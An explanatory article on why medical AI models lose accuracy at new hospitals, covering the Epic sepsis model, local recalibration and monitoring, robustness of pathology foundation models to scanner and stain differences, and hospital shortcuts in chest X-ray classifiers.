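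The fall in AUC can't be attributed entirely to the change of hospital, because the definition of sepsis also changed. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

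The timing of the data alone can make a large difference to a model's measured accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of the program. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they used data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The program's first version counted antibiotics among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

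There is better evidence that the hospital also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. These tests used different methods, but one research group compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters. The program did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

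Epic disputed the first Michigan study. It told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system needs to set its own. It also said the program would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A low threshold may explain the false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

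Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing company documents, reports that Epic also reduced the program's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Youssef and colleagues see this as Epic giving up the idea of one model for every hospital.

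Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
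| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic had also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis.

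Even after local training, the four sites needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. That figure excludes the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the program can't score them reliably. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%. Staff would also still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours.

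### From a silent trial to a rule for switching off

A hospital usually tests the model on its past records first. It then runs the model on current patients without showing staff the output, which researchers call a silent trial. This can reveal faults that don't show up in past records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model hours after its timestamp. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model by Kwong and colleagues whose AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial. After the researchers fixed the problems, its AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of data from silent trials.

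Hiding the model's output also keeps it from influencing the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, and so help create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues could not avoid this risk because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care, but they found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the hospitals adopted the new version.

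The trial should run long enough to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the disease, a rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite. The hospital can then use the model's scores on its own patients to choose a threshold, based on either the share of cases it needs to catch or the number of alerts its staff can handle.

If doctors will see the model's probabilities, the hospital should also check their calibration. The usual correction is

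log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = *a* + *b* × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the model's probability and *p*′ the corrected one. The hospital estimates *a* and *b* by logistic regression on its own patients, with the true diagnosis as the outcome and the model's log odds as the only input. The intercept *a* moves all the probabilities up or down. If *b* is 1, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by e^*a*. When prevalence is the only thing that has changed, this is the same as the Bayes correction for label shift.

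The slope *b* corrects probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. For one model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients, Van Calster and colleagues report an average slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%. A hospital with few cases can fix *b* at 1 and estimate only the intercept.

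As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve the AUC. A hospital whose model ranks patients badly has to retrain or reject it. Retraining produces a new model, which the hospital should test on patients whose data it did not use for retraining.

The hospital needs to keep checking the model once it is in use. It can count alerts and look for changes in the incoming data every day, but it can measure sensitivity and calibration only after diagnoses are confirmed. Checking the AUC alone can miss a loss of calibration. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, according to Van Calster and colleagues. They add that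 a useful model can appear to perform worse, because when a warning leads a doctor to prevent the predicted event, the warning counts as a false alarm in the data.

The hospital should also decide in advance when it would stop using the model. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) proposes introducing a model in stages, with an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop its use based on evidence the hospital specifies beforehand. For a sepsis program, a hospital might decide to suspend alerts if they miss more than half the cases in any six months, and name the person with authority to suspend them. Little is known about how often hospitals follow such rules. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, and no standard method for silent trials.

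### Weighting patients from other hospitals

A hospital with too few cases of its own can try to adjust results from elsewhere. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. In an external test where half the cases were severe, its sensitivity would be 80%. At a hospital where only a fifth of cases are severe, its expected sensitivity would be 71%. Sperrin and colleagues recommend this reweighting when nobody can test the model in the population that will use it.

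Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, do the weighting patient by patient. They first ask where the model will be used. If it will stay at the training hospitals, they use the outside patients to check whether it still works on patients like those it learned from. Each outside patient *x* receives the weight

*w*(*x*) = *f*_training(*x*) ÷ *f*_outside(*x*)

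where each *f* measures how closely the patient resembles that group. A patient of a kind that is common at the training hospitals but rare in the outside data therefore counts for more. To measure resemblance, they use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress patient records and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so a large error marks an unusual patient. The training hospitals can share this network without sharing their records.

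A study of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals tested the weighting method on models that predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure. Each model was trained on patients from four hospitals and tested on patients from the fifth. In four of the five tests, accuracy was worse at the outside hospital. Weighting reduced or eliminated the gap in three of those four, so a different mix of patients explained much of it. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where mortality was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with similar recorded characteristics seem to have had different risks at different hospitals, which weighting by those characteristics can't correct.

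If the outside hospital will use the model, all its patients matter, so the researchers don't weight them. Instead, they report results separately for patients who resemble the training patients and those who don't. Errors were markedly larger in the unfamiliar group at all five hospitals. Part of this difference may come from how they measured error. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). When deaths are uncommon, even a perfectly calibrated model has a higher Brier score in a group where more patients die. But the AUCs also differed between the groups, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

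This method can help explain why a model did badly somewhere, but it is less reliable as a substitute for a local test. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. Two hospitals with similar patients may also have different equipment and routines, which the weights don't include. Youssef and colleagues would still want a pilot at the new hospital.

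### Too few cases, poor labels and flattering adjustments

Many hospitals would struggle to run the tests described here. A hospital with 300 admissions a month, 3% of them with sepsis, would need about 11 months to collect 100 sepsis cases, and it might never collect enough cases of a rare disease. It may also have no statistician. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them at all. Youssef and colleagues argue that even a small amount of local data is useful for adjusting a model. It can help adjust the model's intercept, but a handful of cases can't show whether sensitivity is acceptable.

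Shared services could supply the missing expertise. Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, two of Youssef's co-authors, joined a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of laboratories to test health AI. But a laboratory that uses its own collection of patients is running another external test. To provide local evidence, it would have to analyse each hospital's records, perhaps combining those of several small hospitals with similar equipment and patients.

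Local labels may also be poor. The Sepsis-3 labels in the four-site study left out any patient whom doctors never treated for infection, so a model that misses the same cases as a hospital's doctors will seem more sensitive than it is. Doctors can address this by reviewing a sample of records by hand, including those of patients the model didn't flag, without seeing its scores. This review is slow and adds work for staff who are already short of time.

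A more serious worry is that local adjustment can make a bad model look acceptable. Any model can reach 60% sensitivity at some threshold, even one that assigns scores at random, which does so by flagging 60% of all patients. Recalibration can also hide failure. If a model's scores carry no information, the fitted slope will be close to 0 and every patient will get a probability near the hospital's prevalence. The model will then be well calibrated on average but useless for telling patients apart. A hospital can guard against this by reporting specificity and AUC alongside the adjusted figures, and by testing the model before and after tuning. Wong and colleagues could not report how the second Epic version performs without tuning, because all four sites had tuned it. A hospital without the data to tune the program can therefore learn little from their results about how well it would work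 there.

Adapting a model to each hospital also creates many versions of it. Sperrin and colleagues find tailored models appealing but concede that a large family of them would be hard to maintain and to trace back to their origins. Regulators have begun to set rules for such changes. In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a device together with a plan for modifying it later. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. The developer can then make those changes without a new application, and the plan may allow different versions at different sites. European law requires manufacturers to collect data on how their medical devices perform after sale. These rules cover only software that regulators class as a medical device, and they put most of the work on the manufacturer,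 which may never see the diagnoses a hospital needs to check its own threshold.

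## The case that large and varied training data will close the gap

Testing a model at every hospital takes months and requires cases that many hospitals don't have. Some researchers expect accuracy to depend less on the hospital in the future, which would reduce this work. They think models lose accuracy at new hospitals mainly because developers have trained them on data from too few. If every slide of a cancer comes from one laboratory, nothing in the data separates the cancer's appearance from that laboratory's shade of pink stain. If the slides come from hundreds of laboratories, the cancer appears in many shades, and only the tissue's appearance consistently matches the diagnosis. By this reasoning, a model trained on enough hospitals, stains, scanners and diseases should learn features that work at new hospitals, even those unlike any in its training data.

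Doctors can't label that many images, but foundation models can learn mostly from images without diagnoses. Developers then need far fewer labelled cases to adapt one to a particular task. Pathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, now has dozens of these models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, say that the largest ones have become more robust to changes of scanner and stain simply because their training data are more diverse. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* also presents pretraining on many centres as likely to help, but leaves open how much of the gap it can close alone.

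### From unlabelled slides to a diagnosis

A laboratory makes a digital slide by cutting a thin slice of tissue, staining it and scanning it. The image often has more than 10 billion pixels, too many for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles a few hundred pixels wide. A network called an encoder then turns each tile into a list of numbers called features, often about a thousand of them.

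Self-supervised pretraining adjusts the encoder without using diagnoses. In a common method called DINOv2, the program takes several crops of one tile and changes their colours slightly. It then trains the encoder to match its output for one crop to the output that a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for another. Over millions of tiles, this favours features the crops share, such as the size of the cell nuclei or the arrangement of glands.

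The developers then usually freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its output. For a slide with *n* tiles, whose features are *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, a typical classifier calculates

slide features *z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

probability of disease = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*))

The weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ add up to 1 and give more influence to the tiles that matter for the diagnosis. Training uses the diagnosis of each whole slide to set *w*, *b* and the rule for choosing these weights, so nobody has to mark where the tumour is. A few hundred slides can be enough. When they all come from a single hospital, as they often do, all the variety has to come from the pretraining.

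### CHIEF on slides from 24 hospitals and cohorts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Pathology Foundation Model for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis Prediction*, trained a model called CHIEF in two stages. Its encoder first learned from 15 million unlabelled tiles. They then used 60,530 whole slides from 14 collections, covering 19 parts of the body, to train the part that combines the tiles. This stage used each slide's label and the name of the organ. Because most patients in the large public collections were white, they added 14,190 slides from a hospital in Yantai, China.

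CHIEF's developers tested it on 19,491 other slides from 24 hospitals and cohorts. In the largest test, on detecting cancer, its average AUC was 0.94 over 15 datasets from 11 organs, about 10% to 14% higher than three earlier methods. The AUC exceeded 0.96 on all five sets of biopsies. CHIEF was less accurate at predicting genetic mutations from the look of the tissue. On an outside American collection, its average AUC for this task was 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.89 depending on the mutation, compared with an average of 0.65 for an earlier method.

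These results are good evidence that one pretrained model can be useful at many hospitals. They are weaker evidence about the gap, because the cancer-detection test compares CHIEF with other methods on outside slides, not with its own in-distribution score. The researchers report both kinds of score for one task, detecting a DNA-repair fault in colorectal cancers that helps predict whether immunotherapy will work. CHIEF's AUC stayed between 0.869 and 0.875 in the training collection and two outside ones. But one outside set had only 77 cases, and it came from a platform that had also supplied colon slides for the pretraining, so its slides may have resembled the pretraining slides.

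### PathBench and slides no model has seen

Foundation models train on so much public data that it is hard to find a public test set free of leakage. In *PathBench*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using only private data, 15,888 slides from 8,549 patients at 10 hospitals. They compared 19 encoders on 64 tasks. For each classification task, they trained the same kind of classifier on every encoder's features, using 70% of the cases for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They did this with ten different splits, and also tested all ten classifiers on slides from other hospitals where they had them.

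The table shows AUCs for four of these tasks, first at the hospital that supplied the labelled training cases and then at outside hospitals (averaged if there were two). ResNet50 is an older network pretrained on everyday photographs.

| | ResNet50 | CHIEF | H-Optimus-1 | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides used in pretraining | None | 60,530 | 1 million | 3.1 million |
| Lung tumour: primary or spread from elsewhere | 0.88 → 0.67 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
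| Organ where a lung tumour began | 0.86 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Molecular type of breast cancer | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| Stomach cancer growing along nerves | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.81 |

The three foundation models did better than ResNet50 at the outside hospitals in all of these tasks, but they narrowed the gap on only some of them. The gap almost disappeared for finding a tumour's organ of origin, and Virchow2 more than halved it for telling primary lung tumours from those that had spread. For breast cancer, H-Optimus-1 lost about as much performance as ResNet50, and for tumour growth along nerves, all three foundation models lost slightly more.

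Ma and colleagues credit scale for much of the progress, since the two best models overall, Virchow2 and H-Optimus-1, each learned from at least a million slides. But in their results, Hibou-L, which also learned from more than a million slides, did worse on the lung tumour task than UNI, which learned from about 100,000. Hibou-L's outside AUCs were 0.79 and 0.85, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for UNI. Another model, mSTAR, came fifth overall with only 22,000 slides. The researchers suggest this is because it also learned from pathology reports and gene activity.

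The encoders may not have caused the remaining losses, because the classifiers were trained on one hospital's cases and labels, and the outside hospitals had a different case mix.

### Recovering the hospital from the features

If varied pretraining removed information about the hospital from a model's features, it should be impossible to tell from those features which hospital a slide came from. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 foundation models using their PathoROB benchmark, which covers tissue of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

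In linear probing, one of their methods, the researchers freeze the encoder, collect its features for many tiles, and fit a simple classifier that scores each hospital using a weighted sum of the features. They then measure how often the highest score picks the right hospital for tiles not used in the fitting. Because the classifier is so simple, it can succeed only if the hospital is already easy to identify from the features. It identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work.

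de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, had found much the same in an earlier study of five cancers at five centres. Probes of ten foundation models named the centre correctly 93% to 99% of the time but the type of cancer only 69% to 83% of the time. Other researchers had already shown that X-ray models can recognize hospitals.

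A probe shows that the information is present, but a diagnostic classifier could still ignore it. The robustness index measures how strongly the hospital shapes the features compared with the biology. For each tile, the researchers find the tiles with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours, and check whether each has the same biological class (such as tumour or normal) and the same hospital. In PathoROB the index is

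robustness index = *SO* ÷ (*SO* + *OS*)

where *SO* is the number of neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and *OS* the number of another class from the same hospital. Neighbours that match on both or neither don't count, because they don't show which influence is stronger. The index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 25 match on both, 15 on class only, 5 on hospital only and 5 on neither. The index is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

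The earlier study by de Jong and colleagues used a different formula, which divides the number of all neighbours of the same class by the number of all neighbours from the same hospital. In the same example, this gives 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33. On that scale, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow each scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

Filiot and colleagues calculated the PathoROB index for several widely used models on three of its datasets:

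| | Slides used in pretraining | Several cancers (US archive) | Lymph nodes (Dutch hospitals) | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 6,093 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,359 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
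| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Phikon-v2 scored 0.02 on the lymph nodes, which means that when its nearest neighbours matched on only one of the two, they almost always matched on the hospital. The model scored 0.77 on the oesophagus, so a single score for a model can mislead. The ranking of models varies less across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a newer measure, found that 20 models ranked in much the same order on three datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90.

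### How the hospital gets into the diagnosis

Suppose hospital A supplied most of the tumour slides for training a classifier, and hospital B most of the normal ones. The classifier can then reduce its training errors by giving some weight to features that identify the hospital. These features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of the disease. When hospital B later sends a slide with a tumour, the features that identify the hospital lower the tumour score, while those of the tumour raise it. BIFOLD describes a case in which a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant tile normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

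de Jong and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary errors. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and then examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. With five hospitals, about a fifth of these should have come from the tile's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

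In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed which institutions supplied which cases to measure how much this bias harms diagnosis. In one design, they trained the classifier at some institutions and tested it at others. In a harsher design, each institution supplied only one class of case for training and only the opposite class for testing. The swap would not affect a classifier that relied on the tissue alone. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on UNI, compared with in-distribution tests on the same slides.

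| | New institutions | Classes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of lung cancer | 95% → 93% | 94% → 80% |
| Three types of kidney cancer | 95% → 87% | 95% → 69% |
| Two types of sarcoma | 96% → 87% | 94% → 22% |
| *TP53* mutation in lung cancer | 69% → 50% | 67% → 29% |
| *IDH1* mutation in brain tumours | 92% → 76% | 91% → 29% |

Guessing would be right about half the time in the tasks with two answers, so an accuracy of 22% or 29% means that the classifier was mostly relying on the institution. Few real hospitals would differ in this way, and Lin and colleagues regard the first design as the realistic one. In that design, accuracy fell modestly for lung cancer types but sharply for mutations. For *TP53* it fell to the level of guessing, which suggests that much of the in-distribution score came from recognizing institutions.

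The researchers blame self-supervised pretraining. Two crops of a tile share its stain and scanner as well as its cells, and the encoder isn't trained to distinguish which of these matter to a doctor. To check this explanation, they trained two small encoders on the same slides, one with self-supervision and the other to predict the type of cancer. Classifiers identified the institution that lung slides came from with 79% accuracy using the self-supervised features and 68% using the others. CONCH, a foundation model that learned to match images with text, also lost less accuracy than UNI when the classes were swapped. On kidney cancers, CONCH's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, while UNI's fell from 95% to 69%. If the researchers' explanation is right, more slides alone won't remove information about the hospital from the features.

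### Correcting the features and retraining the encoder

Developers can try to remove the hospital's influence afterwards. Stain normalization adjusts the colours of all slides to a common standard. After normalization in Lin and colleagues' tests on breast cancer tiles, UNI's features still identified the institution with 50% accuracy, down from 67% but far above chance for 13 institutions. Normalization also did not reliably improve diagnosis. Another method, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features and reverses the change. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied it in 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and a combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of them.

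Kömen and colleagues had more success with corrections of this kind, which considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors in their tests but did not eliminate it. de Jong and colleagues doubt that any later correction can cleanly remove information about the hospital. Hospitals treat different patients, so the features that identify the hospital partly overlap with those that identify the disease, and removing one set damages the other.

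Retraining the encoder seems to work better. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with Phikon-v2 rising from 0.47 to 0.81 and Prov-GigaPath from 0.62 to 0.89. On the Dutch lymph-node tiles, Phikon-v2's features grouped by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer before fine-tuning, but by cancer and hardly at all by hospital afterwards. The fine-tuning used no slides from any of the five hospitals.

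The effect on medical tasks was smaller. The average score on 63 tasks, including diagnosis, mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. The researchers also report a 43% gain in overall performance, which they calculated from the models' ranks.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method. It offers an open alternative called SPECTRA. The data are 91 scans of the same block of tissue samples, which a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The researchers trained on 50 of these scans, covering ten stains and five machines, and kept the other 41 for testing. The program takes a tile with one stain and scanner and compares it with 900 tiles that share a different combination. One of the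 900 shows the same spot in the tissue. In simplified form, training minimizes

loss = −log[exp(*s*₊/τ) ÷ (exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*₉₀₀/τ))]

where *s*₁ to *s*₉₀₀ measure how similar the tile's features are to those of each candidate, *s*₊ is the similarity to the correct one, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. The loss is small when the correct tile stands out from the rest. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can show which one is correct.

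SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37, and most ended near 0.9. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index itself to decide when to stop training. Tissue classification accuracy on the same tiles barely changed, which isn't surprising because PathoROB balances classes across hospitals, so a model gains little from ignoring the hospital. Fine-tuning should help most where hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned UNI on diagnostic labels, its accuracy on lung tiles rose from 45% to 65% with the classes swapped, but only from 85% to 86% at new institutions.

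### What more slides have improved

Models trained on larger collections usually have more robust features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. But Phikon-v2 was no more robust than Phikon, despite training on almost ten times as many slides. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, was more robust than bigger models to differences in stains and scanners.

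*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that variety may matter more than volume, but the number of hospitals is a poor measure of variety. Prov-GigaPath, trained on slides from 28 institutions, has an index of 0.62, while the original Virchow, trained on 1.5 million slides from a single institution, has an index of about 0.82. SPECTRA's results suggest that the most useful variety is the same tissue under different conditions, and 50 such scans helped some models more than hundreds of thousands of ordinary slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft tissue tumours, also found that models were more robust when the training included a few slides with varied stains.

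Even a perfect robustness index would not account for every difference between hospitals. Unlabelled slides can't show how a new hospital defines a disease or how common the disease is there, so a classifier can still need a new threshold. The AUCs that PathBench reports for its diagnostic tasks do not reveal this problem. The SPECTRA paper cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. The AUC stayed largely stable but the calibration shifted, and neither a model's size nor the scale of its pretraining reliably predicted how well it would perform when the machine changed.

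Rare diseases are particularly difficult. Wang, Zhao and colleagues think CHIEF would benefit from more slides of rare diseases, and PathBench does not yet cover rare cancers. Lin and colleagues say that one institution may not have cases of every rare type. Developers then have to take each type from a different institution, which gives the classifier the same shortcut as in their harsher experiment.

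## Why scores from the training hospitals come out too high

A model may lose accuracy at a new hospital because it learned shortcuts that don't work outside the training hospitals, or because the new hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. A model that relies on shortcuts needs retraining, but harder patients would lower any model's score, and probably a doctor's too. The original score may also have been too high because the test cases were unusually clear or overlapped with the training data. Researchers can identify which hospital a slide came from using the features that pathology foundation models extract, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct.

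### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues shaped this debate with an experiment on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one convolutional network on the NIH images, another on the Mount Sinai images, and a third on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at those two hospital systems for testing and kept the Indiana images as an external test. The table shows the AUCs for pneumonia.

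| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two models that were each trained at a single hospital system scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested at the other's hospital system. They also scored a little lower in Indiana, but chance could explain those differences.

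The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data did at least as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as among NIH patients (0.733) or Mount Sinai patients (0.805). It appears to have had the largest drop only because its AUC was 0.931 when patients from the two training systems were tested together. That score is puzzling because it is higher than the model's AUC at any one hospital system.

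### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The explanation lies in how common pneumonia was at each place: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Imagine a program that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. To find its AUC, take random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and count ties as half. Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, and of the 138,648 without it, 79.9% came from the NIH. A random pair therefore falls into one of four groups:

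| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.201 = 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.799 = 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% | Wrong |

AUC = 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857

The sum simplifies to the average of the two shares, (0.915 + 0.799) ÷ 2. Zech and colleagues tried this ranking on their test set, where the proportions were slightly different, and got an AUC of 0.861. That is higher than any AUC their networks achieved within a single hospital system, even though the ranking doesn't involve examining the lungs.

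The same arithmetic explains the 0.931. In about three quarters of the pairs, the two patients come from different hospital systems, and ranking them by hospital system alone orders 98% of those pairs correctly. Given its AUCs within each system, the jointly trained model must also have ordered about 98% of them correctly. The model trained only at Mount Sinai ordered roughly 89% correctly, and the one trained only at the NIH 79%. Neither of these two could learn from its training data that pneumonia was far more common at one system than the other, so their success probably reflects real differences in how ill the patients looked, along with cues such as portable scanners.

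The network could have detected where an image came from. A separate network trained to identify the hospital system was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. It relied heavily on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but it could also identify the source from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

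### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether the difference in prevalence encouraged the model to use the hospital as a predictor, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sites varied. The column for the hospital alone uses the averaging rule above.

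| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | New patients, same two systems | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as in the in-distribution test. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the in-distribution AUC rose by up to 0.16, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana.

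The Indiana column may also show that the models got worse at recognizing pneumonia, since the AUC there fell from 0.732 to 0.641. This is much less certain than the inflated scores at the training hospitals, which are based on far more cases. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

The problem can also arise inside one hospital system. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. A model trained and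 used at only one hospital could therefore still partly recognize departments.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

In the first year of the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one public collection and their comparison images from another. COVID-19 prevalence was 100% in one source and 0% in the other, a more extreme imbalance than any in the pneumonia experiment. In *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how this imbalance affects accuracy.

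In one experiment without COVID-19 images, the researchers trained two networks to tell pneumonia from normal X-rays, using the NIH collection and a collection of children's X-rays. When both classes came from the NIH collection, each network was 77% accurate. When both came from the children's collection, the networks were 97% and 98% accurate. When the normal images came from one collection and the pneumonia images from the other, accuracy was 99% to 100%, regardless of which collection supplied which class.

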